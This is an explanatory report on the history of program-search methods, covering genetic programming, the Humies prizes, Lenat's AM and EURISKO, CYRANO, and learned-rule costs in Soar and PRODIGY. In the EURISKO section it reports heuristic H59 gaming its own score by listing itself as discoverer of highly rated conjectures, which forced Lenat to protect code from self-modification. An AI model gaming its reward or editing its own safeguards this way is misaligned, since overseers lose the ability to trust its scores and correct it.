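A run with 500 programs, 50 generations and 20 cases requires 500,000 evaluations, which take half a second if each takes a microsecond. Designing a circuit takes far longer. A population of 100,000 circuits over 50 generations requires five million simulations. At one second each, these would take 58 days on one processor, or 83 minutes on 1,000. Genetic programming is much easier to divide among processors than alpha-beta search because they can test different candidates without waiting for each other's results.

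Langdon notes that evaluating fitness usually takes the most computing time. Graphics processors made it faster, but they contain many small processors that must all carry out the same instruction at once, while the programs in a population use different ones. Langdon built an interpreter that cycles through the types of instruction, and each program runs only when its next type comes up. With five types, a program may be idle four-fifths of the time, but 1,000 processors still do the work of about 200. Langdon used populations of over five million programs to pick out useful data from more than a million gene-chip features.

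Rough fitness scores can also save time, because they only have to determine which programs reproduce. If 20 of 1,000 test cases are usually enough to identify the better of two programs, using only 20 allows 50 times as many programs to be evaluated in the same computing time.

### What counts as human-competitive

Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria. Since 2004 an annual competition, the Humies, has given prizes for such results from any kind of evolutionary computation. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, counted how many of the first 42 winners met each criterion.

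| The result… | Winners, 2004–2013 |
|---|---|
| matches or improves on a patented invention, or is patentable today | 10 |
| equals or beats one that a peer-reviewed journal published as new science | 20 |
| equals or beats one in an archive kept by recognised experts | 8 |
| is publishable as new science, even ignoring that a machine produced it | 29 |
| equals or beats the latest in a series of human solutions to a long-standing problem | 25 |
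| equals or beats something that was an achievement when first discovered | 25 |
| solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| wins or holds its own in a contest with people or human-written programs | 9 |

Some of the criteria for human-competitive results are much easier to meet than others. A result can qualify by matching an invention whose patent expired long ago. Koza's list also includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

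### A filter grown from an embryo

In 1996 Koza and three colleagues used genetic programming to design a lowpass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. In this kind of run, the evolved program is a set of instructions for growing a circuit from an embryo. The embryo is a minimal circuit with an input, an output and a wire between them that the instructions can change. A program could build a simple filter in four steps:

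1. Split the wire into two, one after the other, with a junction between them.
2. Connect the junction to ground with a new wire.
3. Turn the new wire into a capacitor, which diverts high frequencies to ground.
4. Turn one of the other wires into an inductor, a coil that resists high frequencies.

This makes one rung of a ladder, and further instructions can add more rungs. The program also contains the numbers that set each component's size.

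A circuit simulator then calculates the output at many frequencies. Suppose the filter should pass a 1-volt signal up to 1,000 Hz and block it above 2,000 Hz. A candidate that lets through 0.9 volts at 500 Hz and 0.3 volts at 4,000 Hz has errors of 0.1 and 0.3. A simple score adds up the errors at, say, 100 frequencies and gives extra weight to those outside a set tolerance. Koza's specification required performance equal to that of a fifth-order elliptic filter, an efficient design from the 1930s.

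The best circuit in the first, random generation had one capacitor connected to ground. It filtered poorly because a single capacitor can at most halve a signal each time the frequency doubles, but later generations could build on it. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. In a simple design, 14 such components can cut a signal by a factor of about 16,000 (2^14) when the frequency doubles. The ladder met the specification and fell within the terms of a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917.

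This run reproduced a 79-year-old invention, but other runs produced more original designs. Koza describes two groups of six patented designs, one of circuits and one of lenses. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the patent it was meant to match. The other ten either avoided the patent's wording or solved the problem in a new way. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions, and nothing in the search favors the patented one.

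### Five tenfold increases

Koza's main evidence on computing power comes from one research group, which used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002. The last row of the table covers unusually long runs on the fifth system.

| System | Period | Speedup over previous row | Human-competitive results | Most substantial kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISP machine, one processor | 1987–1994 | – | 0 | Toy problems |
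| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 22 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 7.3 | 2 | Circuit design extended to physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 9.4 | 12 | Six 21st-century patented inventions |
| The same, in 29-day runs | 2002 | 9.3 | – | Two patentable new inventions |

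The total increase was about 130,000-fold, or 17 doublings. The new inventions were controllers, which keep a machine or process at a desired setting, and rules for tuning them. They outperformed standard tuning rules from the engineering literature, and the group received a US patent in 2005.

Faster machines made some of this work possible. Each run that reproduced a post-2000 circuit took 80 hours and about 10^17 processor cycles. On the original LISP machine, one run would have taken about 127 years.

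It is less clear that each tenfold increase caused the next kind of result, because Koza's group worked on different problems with each machine. The order of the results also partly reflects when the patents were issued. Nobody could have reproduced a 21st-century patent in 1996, and a patent from 2001 is not necessarily harder to match than one from 1953. The group also chose projects whose success would count as competitive with human work, so the number of human-competitive results depends on which problems it attempted.

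Its methods changed too. In the 1990s Koza introduced subroutines that evolve along with the main program, and then operations that let evolution change how a program is divided into subroutines. Langdon says gene duplication in biology inspired these operations. Better software and growing experience could therefore explain some of the progress.

The number of results did not rise steadily with computing power either. The Parsytec and the newer Pentium system each produced 12 results. If the Parsytec ran continuously for five years and the Pentium system for two, the Pentium system used about 27 times as many cycles. However, Koza claims that the results became more substantial, and harder problems would take more cycles each.

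The 29-day runs come closest to a controlled test because the machine stayed the same. They lasted over eight times as long as the group's average run of 3.4 days. But Koza's tables do not compare them with shorter runs on the same problem, which might have found the same inventions. A better experiment would run the same software on one problem, such as Campbell's filter, a hundred times at each of several amounts of computation. The share of successful runs at each amount would directly measure how much more computation helps.

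The wider record has similar limits. The 2003 abstract *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* reported 36 human-competitive results, and Koza's list had 76 seven years later. Computers became much faster in that time, but more research groups were also working on the method. In 2010 Koza predicted that faster computers would bring an increasing flow of results, since an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later. Prize lists are a poor test of this prediction because the number of winners each year is limited.

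### How much people supply

People choose the building blocks and write the fitness function, which may be much of the work. Koza replies that choosing the building blocks usually takes little expertise. For lenses, the evolved programs listed materials, distances and surface curvatures in the format that optical designers already use. The group did not supply rules of thumb for designing a good lens.

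The fitness function often contains more knowledge. A circuit simulator draws on decades of physics and engineering, and without it the program would have no way to evaluate candidate filters. Koza lists good simulators among the conditions that favour genetic programming, along with problems that have a clear objective but no known way to program a solution.

Kannappan and colleagues found that many Humies winners combined human knowledge with evolution. Koza's group had proposed judging a result by its ratio of artificial to human intelligence, with a high ratio being better. Kannappan and colleagues prefer to judge it by how much the machine adds, regardless of how much people supply. A chip design with 1 or 2% more transistors can be valuable even if engineers did most of the work. They add in their slides, *Analyzing a decade of Human-competitive (“HUMIE”) winners*, that withholding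 existing knowledge could greatly reduce the number of useful results. Two of the authors had won eight Humies between them, so they knew the field well but were not neutral judges of it.

### Comparison with simpler searches

Random search would almost never find a circuit like Campbell's. Suppose a random component has a 1% chance of having a useful position and size. The chance that 14 components are all useful is then 10^−28. If a program can add the components one at a time, and each improves the score, it needs about 100 attempts per component, or 1,400 in total. This advantage disappears when no single component helps until several others are in place.

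A problem from pure mathematics allowed a direct comparison. A finite algebra is a small set of elements with one or more operations for combining them. Mathematicians look for expressions, built from these operations, that compute particular functions, such as the discriminator, which takes x, y and z and returns z if x and y are equal, and x otherwise. With three elements there are only 27 inputs, so 27 fitness cases test an expression completely, but there are 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, possible functions. An expression that gets 20 cases right gives the search a much better starting point than a random guess.

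Exhaustive and random search were far too slow for all but the easiest of these problems. A construction based on a theorem was faster but produced enormously long expressions. Kannappan and colleagues report that genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or length. Lee Spector, who co-wrote the review, led this work, which won the Humies gold medal in 2008.

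The earlier methods did not include hill climbing, which repeatedly changes a single candidate and keeps the changes that improve its score. The comparison therefore shows the value of guiding the search by fitness, but not that a population or crossover is necessary. Langdon notes that researchers have also searched for programs using local search and even methods without randomness. SRBench, a benchmark for finding formulas that fit data, tests genetic methods alongside others.

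### Bloat and general programming

Evolved programs tend to grow without a matching improvement in performance, a problem known as bloat. For example, adding x − x to a formula leaves its answers unchanged but makes it slower to evaluate. If the average program doubled in size every ten generations, programs in generation 50 would take 32 times as long to run as those at the start. The last ten generations would use about half of the run's computing time, so extra computing power would add fewer generations than expected.

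The usual remedy is to limit the size or depth of the trees, although Langdon warns that this has its own risks. Another remedy is to select for small size as well as good performance. SAT solvers delete learned clauses for a similar reason.

Genetic programming has had less success at writing general software. Kannappan and colleagues classed 20 of the 42 winners as design problems and only four as programming problems. A filter with one badly chosen component may still work fairly well, but a sorting program with one wrong comparison may fail every test. Langdon argues that a method can handle large problems only if it divides them into parts automatically. Researchers have tried several ways to evolve programs from reusable modules, but none became popular.

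Repairing software has gone better, because most of the program already works and its tests can check each change. Le Goues and colleagues fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each, according to the title of their winning 2012 paper.

Some evolved programs can also modify themselves. In 1996 Spector and Stoffel gave programs functions to change their own structure while running, and Koza quotes their report that this let the programs solve problems they otherwise could not. In the PushGP system, programs can handle code as data, so they can evolve their own breeding operators. Such programs are reflective by Maes's definition, but an external fitness test still scores each candidate.

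### The awards in 2025 and 2026

The Humies consider only evolutionary methods, so their record cannot show how often another method would have done better. Kannappan and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 early winners used either genetic programming or genetic algorithms, the latter of which usually evolve strings of values instead of programs. This count leaves out the losing entries, so it does not give a success rate. They also marked only eight of the 42 as using data that might contain measurement noise, so most of the winning searches used reliable data.

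Genetic programming still wins Humies prizes. According to *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present*, it contributed to one of the four prizes in 2025, a bronze for designing crystals that are easier to press into tablets. That year's gold went to a genetic algorithm combined with evolved neural networks. In 2026, genetic programming or a close variant contributed to the gold and both bronzes. Language models now propose the programs in some entries, including a silver winner in 2025.

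The standard also became stricter in 2026, when the organisers replaced the eight criteria with four. The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 requires a patentable new invention, a new scientific result in a peer-reviewed journal, a better solution to an indisputably difficult problem than the latest human one, or a win in a regulated contest. Matching an old patent no longer counts, so Campbell's filter would probably not qualify today. If a result owes most of its success to deep learning, the judges consider what the result contributes to evolutionary computation.

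The 2026 gold went to Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023) for *AutoNumerics-Zero*, which evolves programs for calculating mathematical functions such as the exponential, e^x. Mathematicians often calculate these with series that become as accurate as anyone wants if they include enough terms. A computer needs only limited accuracy, which leaves room for shorter calculations. For x between 0 and 1, the start of the usual series, 1 + x + x²/2, is wrong by up to 0.22. The formula

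1.0088 + 0.8547x + 0.8460x²

needs no more additions or multiplications, but its largest error is only about 0.009.

Mathematicians already know how to find the best numbers for a formula of this shape, but AutoNumerics-Zero also searches for the shape of the calculation. In their prize entry, Real, Rossini and colleagues (2026) report that this search systematically found more efficient algorithms than traditional mathematical derivation did. They also tested it on functions difficult for standard series, including the Airy function, which oscillates.

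## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

EURISKO could change its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that determined what it tried next, whereas most genetic programming keeps the rules for choosing and breeding candidates fixed during a run. Douglas Lenat began the project at Stanford University in 1976, after an earlier program, AM, had slowed down, apparently because it lacked new heuristics.

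### AM

AM explored elementary mathematics without a particular problem to solve. It started with concepts from set theory and 243 hand-written heuristics, which it used to propose new concepts, look for examples of them and rate how interesting they were. It kept an agenda of tasks and worked on the one with the highest rating.

Each concept had a definition in Lisp, a language in which programs are lists that other programs can take apart and change. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of a test for whether two sets are equal:

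1. If both sets are empty, answer yes. If only one is, answer no.
2. Pick an element of the first set.
3. Check that it is also in the second set. If it isn't, answer no.
4. Remove it from both sets and return to step 1.

AM produced a version that skipped step 3 and removed any one element from each set. This version tests whether two sets have the same number of elements. It answers yes for {a, b} and {c, d}, because both sets run out at the same time. The test led AM to the concept of number. Another heuristic was to look at inputs for which a function gives an extreme result. For the function that lists a number's divisors, this picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

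AM achieved less the longer it ran. It found that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and it found Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But it had no way to determine that the first is far more important to mathematics. Lenat's first explanation was that AM had moved on to number theory with heuristics meant for sets and could not create better ones, which EURISKO was supposed to do.

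### Units, agendas and Worth

EURISKO stored each concept as a unit, a record with named slots. These are some of the slots in its unit for a weapon in a war game:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical object | classes it belongs to |
| Rarity | 1 in 9 | one of nine weapons examined was an energy gun |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | how useful energy guns are on a ship |
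| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | how useful this unit has been to the program |
| MyCreator | DLenat | who or what created the unit |

Both scores ran from 0 to 1,000. Worth fell because simulated battles showed that enough armour made ships immune to energy guns. MyWorth fell because EURISKO had spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and gained little from the comparisons.

The program ran three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics to apply to it. After each task it recorded the time, the memory used and the results. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might make it succeed later.

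Heuristics were units too. A heuristic had a slot for a quick test of whether it might be relevant, another for a slower, more careful test, several slots for actions, and a Worth. It therefore had the same form as a weapon or a set. Lenat made no distinction between rules and rules about rules, so any heuristic that could modify units could also modify heuristics, including itself.

### One change, from proposal to credit

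The clearest example of a successful change involves a heuristic Lenat calls R26, which compares two slots of the same unit. If the usually less interesting slot turns out to be the more interesting one, R26 creates a similar unit with the two slots' contents rearranged. For instance, a concept's examples are usually more interesting than its non-examples. But the non-examples of "numbers that are products of two smaller numbers" include the primes, so it is worth making them a concept of their own.

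EURISKO changed R26 as follows:

1. **Proposal.** It applied R26 to R26's own unit and compared two of its conditions, the check for available computing time and the quick test of relevance. Time is usually a minor consideration, but R26 was slow and tended to set off a great deal of further work, so here the time condition was unusually important.
2. **Change.** It created R26′, a copy whose relevance test also required plenty of computing time before the next task.
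3. **Credit.** As the program ran, R26′ gained Worth and R26 lost it. EURISKO eventually archived the original.

Other changes failed. In one case, EURISKO replaced "and" with "or" in the quick test of a heuristic called H12. The new version passed the quick test much more often but passed the careful test no more often, so it only wasted time. EURISKO deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each rule only some of the time while recording the results, and kept two, one in modified form.

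Heuristics could manipulate their own scores. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why, but eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could edit any code in the program, including an ordinary safeguard, Lenat had to add a small protected layer that the rest of EURISKO could not change. Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had created, and it was one of the first to be deleted.

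### The fleet game

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 units. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, giving about 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different designs.

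Lenat started the program with a fleet of 20 large ships, close to the design that the game's publishers had calculated to be best. EURISKO then repeated this cycle:

- It changed the fleet in ways the rules allowed.
- It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
- It compared the fleets and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner's design.
- It tested the proposed rules against records of earlier battles. If several survived, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight.
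- It used the successful rules to guide the next changes.

The changes were random at first but soon tended towards more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. One general rule was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

In a typical tournament battle, 20 large enemy ships destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost five of their own. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left and EURISKO had over 40. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a new design won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

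This took 1,300 hours of processor time on Xerox 1100 Lisp machines. That was enough for at most 39,000 battles if each took two minutes, or 2,600 if each took 30. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, about 108 times in all. He deleted heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

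Most of this was object-level search scored by a simulator, much like evolving circuits with genetic programming. The simulator applied the same rules as the tournament, so any loophole that worked in simulation would work in a real match. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

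The metalevel part was the discovery of design rules that guided later changes. Lenat did not report a run of the same simulator with only random changes, so the tournament victories do not show how much these rules helped. Another experiment, a simulation of evolving animals, provides some evidence. Lenat reports that the simulation made almost no progress with random mutations and progressed quickly when heuristics guided them, but he gives no figures.

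### Results in mathematics and chip design

EURISKO had no simulated battles to score its work in mathematics. It started with about 200 concepts and ran for about 500 hours:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| New concepts considered | about 1,000 |
| Judged interesting by the program and later by people | 200 |
| Valuable new heuristics among them | 11 |
| Useful new kinds of slot among them | 7 |

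One of the 11 heuristics was to look for a fast way to calculate an inverse function before using it at all. EURISKO derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is quick but whose inverse, finding all the factors of a number, is slow. But none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had seemed to lack. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that EURISKO represented mathematics too rigidly.

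EURISKO spent about a quarter of its time working in mathematics trying to create heuristics and kinds of slot. If that share applied to all 500 hours, the 18 useful results took about seven hours each, and the other 182 interesting concepts took about two hours each, including the time spent on bad ones.

EURISKO spent about ten times as much time designing three-dimensional computer chips as it did on the fleets. About one in 500 plausible candidate designs was interesting. One of these, a small device that computes two logical functions at once, became the basic building block for the project's later designs. EURISKO could work out what a proposed device would do, but it depended on an expert, James Gibbons, who advised Lenat to describe circuits at a higher level and looked for ways to build the promising ones.

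### Why heuristics were harder to improve

Lenat found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an object-level concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. In the fleet game, a dozen battles would take between 24 minutes and six hours. If testing a rule for creating heuristics required a dozen heuristics, with a dozen battles for each, one test would take between five hours and three days. Testing becomes much slower at each level, even without counting the time spent choosing and applying the rules.

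Random changes were also more likely to do damage. In Lisp, EQ checks whether two items are the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. EURISKO found that EQ is faster and a special case of EQUAL, so it replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Two separate copies of the same list are EQUAL but not EQ, so this change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, though a few improved the program.

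EURISKO's changes to its own control loop went even worse, and Lenat reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Storing the loop as units was still useful. EURISKO recorded how long each function normally took, which helped it detect infinite loops and new heuristics whose quick tests were slower than their careful ones.

### The match between Lisp and mathematics

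Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* revised the original explanation for AM's success and gave representation a central role. AM worked on short Lisp programs, and many mathematical concepts are short when written in Lisp, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists.

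Heuristics did not have this advantage. In early versions of EURISKO, each heuristic had one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, some over a page long. When the program changed these blocks the way AM had changed definitions, the results were terrible. AM had run into the same trouble when its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

Lenat's remedy was to divide the code among many specialised slots. For instance, many heuristics printed something at the end, so he created a slot for final printing and moved that code there. Over several years, the average amount of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO also learned to create slots, about one for every seven new heuristics, but much of the improvement came from Lenat's redesign rather than from longer runs or faster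 computers.

### Doubts about the explanations

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised the research on AM for describing an impressive program without making its techniques clear. Lenat agreed that AI research needed better standards of reporting and admitted some sloppiness, but maintained that AM's control structure worked as described. He had not explained the individual heuristics in enough detail. The thesis listed 243, which the program implemented in about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large, because he had sometimes combined several rules into one.

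The objection matters because AM's performance was difficult to replicate, according to a later account from the University of Edinburgh. Very little research built on AM, according to the same account.

In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) objected that Lenat had offered three explanations in turn without testing any of them rigorously. The first two were the lack of new heuristics and the match between Lisp and mathematics. The third, from *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, written with Edward Feigenbaum, was a lack of general knowledge about the world. Dietterich quotes that paper as saying that the limit "was not what we expected (cpu time)", which is the most direct statement from EURISKO's designer that more computing power would not have been enough. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* argues that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in to perform a complex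 task well. This judgment is based on experience with the programs, not on running one for longer.

Dietterich suspected a simpler explanation for AM's success: its ways of combining concepts produced so many interesting ones that it hardly needed heuristics. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had written a set of operations that a program could apply by brute force. With them, the program rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and many other concepts without changing any Lisp definitions. If Dietterich was right, even AM's success came largely from generic search. Shen's result only partly supports this, because a person who already knows the mathematics can choose operations that lead to it quickly.

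### CYRANO

Ken Haase at MIT tried to repeat the work by rebuilding parts of AM and EURISKO in a program called CYRANO. Haase (1987) concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts to make further discoveries, or it will stop at a fixed level however long it runs.

AM's step from sets to numbers is an example. A heuristic called CANONIZE replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so that all lists of three elements became (T T T). Lenat named these lists "numbers". But CANONIZE worked by recognising simple changes to lists, such as adding or rearranging elements. The new lists had no structure left for it to work on, so it was never useful again.

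CYRANO instead defined a number as a class, such as the class of all lists with five elements, and could group these classes again in the same way. In principle, it could then divide the numbers into classes such as odd and even.

The difference affects what a program can gain from more computing power. Suppose a program starts with 200 concepts and can combine any two in one way. That gives 40,000 ordered pairs, and a faster computer only finishes them sooner. If the program can also combine the results, the number of possibilities is roughly squared in each round, reaching 1.6 billion in the second. The program no longer runs out of combinations to try, but it needs good heuristics to choose among them. Haase had ideas for discarding poor concepts early, but reported that CYRANO had not yet advanced far enough to show whether they worked.

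### The recovered program

For decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could run EURISKO, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. After Lenat died in 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (2023) finding the code in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's thesis named the files containing AM, and a search for those names led to his directories, which had been password-protected while he was alive. Another user then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" on Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system that Xerox computers used. The Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* also lists it as running.

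By a rough calculation, the 1,300 hours of computing for the fleet design would take a little over two minutes today. *Takeuchi function of various types* (1984), a list of benchmark results, records that a Xerox 1100 took 11.195 seconds in 1981 to run a small test program that makes 63,609 function calls. If a modern processor core takes five nanoseconds per call, it finishes the same program in about 0.3 milliseconds, which is 35,000 times as fast.

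This estimate is probably too optimistic for the recovered program. EURISKO spent much of its time looking things up in memory, which has sped up less than processors have, and Medley runs on an emulated machine. If together these made the program 30 times slower than estimated, the run would still take only about an hour. A run with 1,000 times as much computation would take about 46 days on one core.

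Faster computers would not speed up Lenat's own work. He inspected the program after every 12 hours of machine time, which would now take about 37 seconds even at the slower estimate. If each of the 108 inspections took half an hour, they would take 54 hours in total, compared with one hour of computing. A run 1,000 times as long, inspected as often, would need 108,000 inspections, so in practice EURISKO would have to run without them.

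Nobody appears to have published the results of a long modern run. The instructions with the runnable copy of Lenat's program explain how to compile and start it but give no results, and the Medley Interlisp Project's *2025 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* does not mention EURISKO. The fleet game would be a good first test, because researchers could measure progress with simulated battles against the 1981 fleet instead of judging the heuristics. The archive contains files related to Traveller, but White_Flame found them mixed in with others, so someone would first have to work out which belong to the version that won.

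## The cost of reasoning about one's own reasoning

Lenat gave only a rough estimate of how much computation EURISKO needed to test a heuristic. Other researchers measured a metalevel's effect on running time more carefully, by comparing their programs with and without learned rules. They found that a correct rule could reduce the number of steps and still make the program slower.

### How Soar learns from getting stuck

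John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar, a general problem-solving program, in the 1980s. Soar stores its knowledge as if-then rules and compares their conditions with a working memory of current facts. Matching rules propose actions and supply preferences among them. If these preferences do not determine the next action, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

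In the eight-puzzle, for example, the player slides numbered tiles into the one blank cell of a 3 × 3 frame. Suppose two tiles could move and no rule ranks one move above the other. In the subgoal, Soar compares each tile's position with the target arrangement. It gives a move a good rating if it puts a tile in its final place and a bad one if it moves a tile out of its final place. Soar then returns to the puzzle with a preference between the two moves.

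*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how the program learns from resolving an impasse in a subgoal. It stores the subgoal's result as a new rule, called a chunk. It traces the result back to the facts that the subgoal used and that existed before the subgoal began, and these become the rule's conditions. The rule leaves out facts that played no part, so it also applies in other positions. When a similar choice comes up, the rule settles it without an impasse.

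These subgoals are a metalevel by Cox and Raja's definition, because Soar uses them to decide how to continue its own reasoning. But unlike EURISKO, Soar cannot rewrite its rules. They are compiled code that it cannot inspect, and chunking only adds new ones.

Dietterich argues in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* that this kind of learning adds speed but no knowledge. With unlimited computing power, the program would behave the same before and after learning. In practice, learning can also make the answers worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect* that a learned rule may supply a solution so readily that the program misses a better one its original method would have found. Chunking is therefore mainly a substitute for computing power, and is worthwhile only if it saves more computation than it uses.

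### When a correct rule slows the program

A program has to check whether a learned rule applies, and it pays for this check even when the answer is no. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required the total benefit of a rule to exceed the total cost of testing it. The average utility of a rule at each decision is

saving per use × frequency of use − matching cost.

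Suppose a program takes 15 milliseconds to check a rule at every decision, and the rule saves 200 milliseconds in the 5% of decisions where it applies. The saving averages 10 milliseconds per decision, so the rule slows the program by an average of 5 milliseconds per decision, even if it is always right. Learned rules often slow programs down in this way, which is known as the utility problem.

A faster computer does not solve the problem. If it runs everything ten times as fast, the time the rule saves falls to 1 millisecond per decision and the time it uses falls to 1.5 milliseconds, so the program would still run faster without the rule.

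Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, give an example in which Soar has to find a route of four steps across a grid. Each point has four neighbours. With good guidance, Soar considers four options at each step, or 16 in total. It then learns a rule that applies whenever four connections lead from the current point to the goal. This is correct, and it covers every pair of points that are four steps apart. But to match it, Soar follows every possible path of up to four steps, which creates

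4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340

partial matches. The guidance that had led directly to the goal is not among the rule's conditions. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) note that leaving it out makes a rule more general, but allows it to search exponentially many paths even if the original search was highly directed.

For a route of eight steps, the original search considers 32 options, while the learned rule creates 87,380 partial matches. The learned rule moves the search from Soar's problem solving to its rule matcher, which always searches for every match and cannot use guidance about where to search. A computer 1,000 times as fast could match rules for routes about five steps longer in the same time (log 1,000 / log 4).

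### PRODIGY's test of each rule

In Steven Minton's experiments, the planning program PRODIGY dealt with the utility problem by discarding rules that took more time to check than they saved. PRODIGY worked out why a choice had succeeded, failed or interfered with another goal, and turned the explanation into a general rule for later choices. It simplified the rule to make it quicker to check, then monitored how much time the rule took and saved during further problem solving.

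Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. In Minton's tests on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop, the remaining rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. Simplifying and monitoring the rules were both critical to this result.

The speedup was smaller than search theory had suggested. The benefit of a lower branching factor should grow exponentially with problem size, but Zito-Wolf could not clearly see such growth in Minton's results. The learning also depended on people, who supplied ways to simplify rules for each domain and ordered the training problems from easiest to hardest. The most useful rules came from simple examples, since those learned from complex examples tended to be too specific to be worth keeping.

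Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, found that a program called STATIC matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's domains by analysing the definition of each problem beforehand, so PRODIGY might not have needed the experience. According to Etzioni, PRODIGY's learning depends on finding explanations that are not recursive, meaning that they do not refer back to themselves. Its success would therefore carry over only to domains with such explanations.

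Measuring a rule's utility is also difficult. Several rules may contribute to the same saving, so a poor rule can be credited with part of what a good one saved. A later system, *COMPOSER*, replaced PRODIGY's rough estimates with a statistical method, which requires enough sample problems to show that a rule helps.

### Making expensive rules impossible

Tambe and colleagues preferred to prevent expensive rules rather than test each one. In all eight tasks they measured, learning reduced the number of actions by a factor of 5 to 14, but in four of them matching took longer overall. The worst case was a magic-square puzzle, in which Soar needed about a seventh as many actions but spent 25 times as long matching for each one, so total matching time quadrupled after only five new rules. The problem was severe but uncommon, occurring in only these four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history.

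The remedy was to ban facts with several values, such as a list of all the points connected to a given point. Instead, each point has one neighbour above, one below, one to the left and one to the right. With this change, a rule learned from a route that goes up, right, up and right follows only one path and creates four partial matches. The rule is also less general, so Soar needs 25 such rules to cover everything the original rule did, but matching all 25 creates only 100 partial matches instead of 340.

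The table shows running times in seconds for the four tasks with expensive rules.

| Task | Old form, before → after learning | Restricted form, before → after learning | Rules learned, old → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 28.7 → 34.6 | 26.7 → 8.9 | 11 → 86 |
| Two queens | 4.5 → 13.5 | 3.6 → 0.4 | 3 → 3 |
| Grid | 23.4 → 12.7 | 19.8 → 3.1 | 17 → 142 |
| Magic square | 13.9 → 18.7 | 12.6 → 2.7 | 5 → 5 |

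In the restricted form, learning made every task at least three times as fast. These times exclude the extra practice Soar needed to learn more rules, on problems that Tambe and colleagues chose by hand. In the worst case, the restriction saves no work because the program needs exponentially many narrow rules to replace one broad rule. Even then, the work increases gradually as the program meets new cases, rather than all at once when it learns a single rule.

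### A hundred thousand learned rules

Even rules that each take little time to match might slow a program down if it learned enough of them. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested this with Dispatcher-Soar, a program that worked out how to route messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 problems. The number of partial matches per decision did not increase. On ten separate test problems, the number of decisions fell sharply at first and then more slowly as the program learned. But the time per decision rose from 1.28 seconds by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 rules learned, and Doorenbos and colleagues could not explain why.

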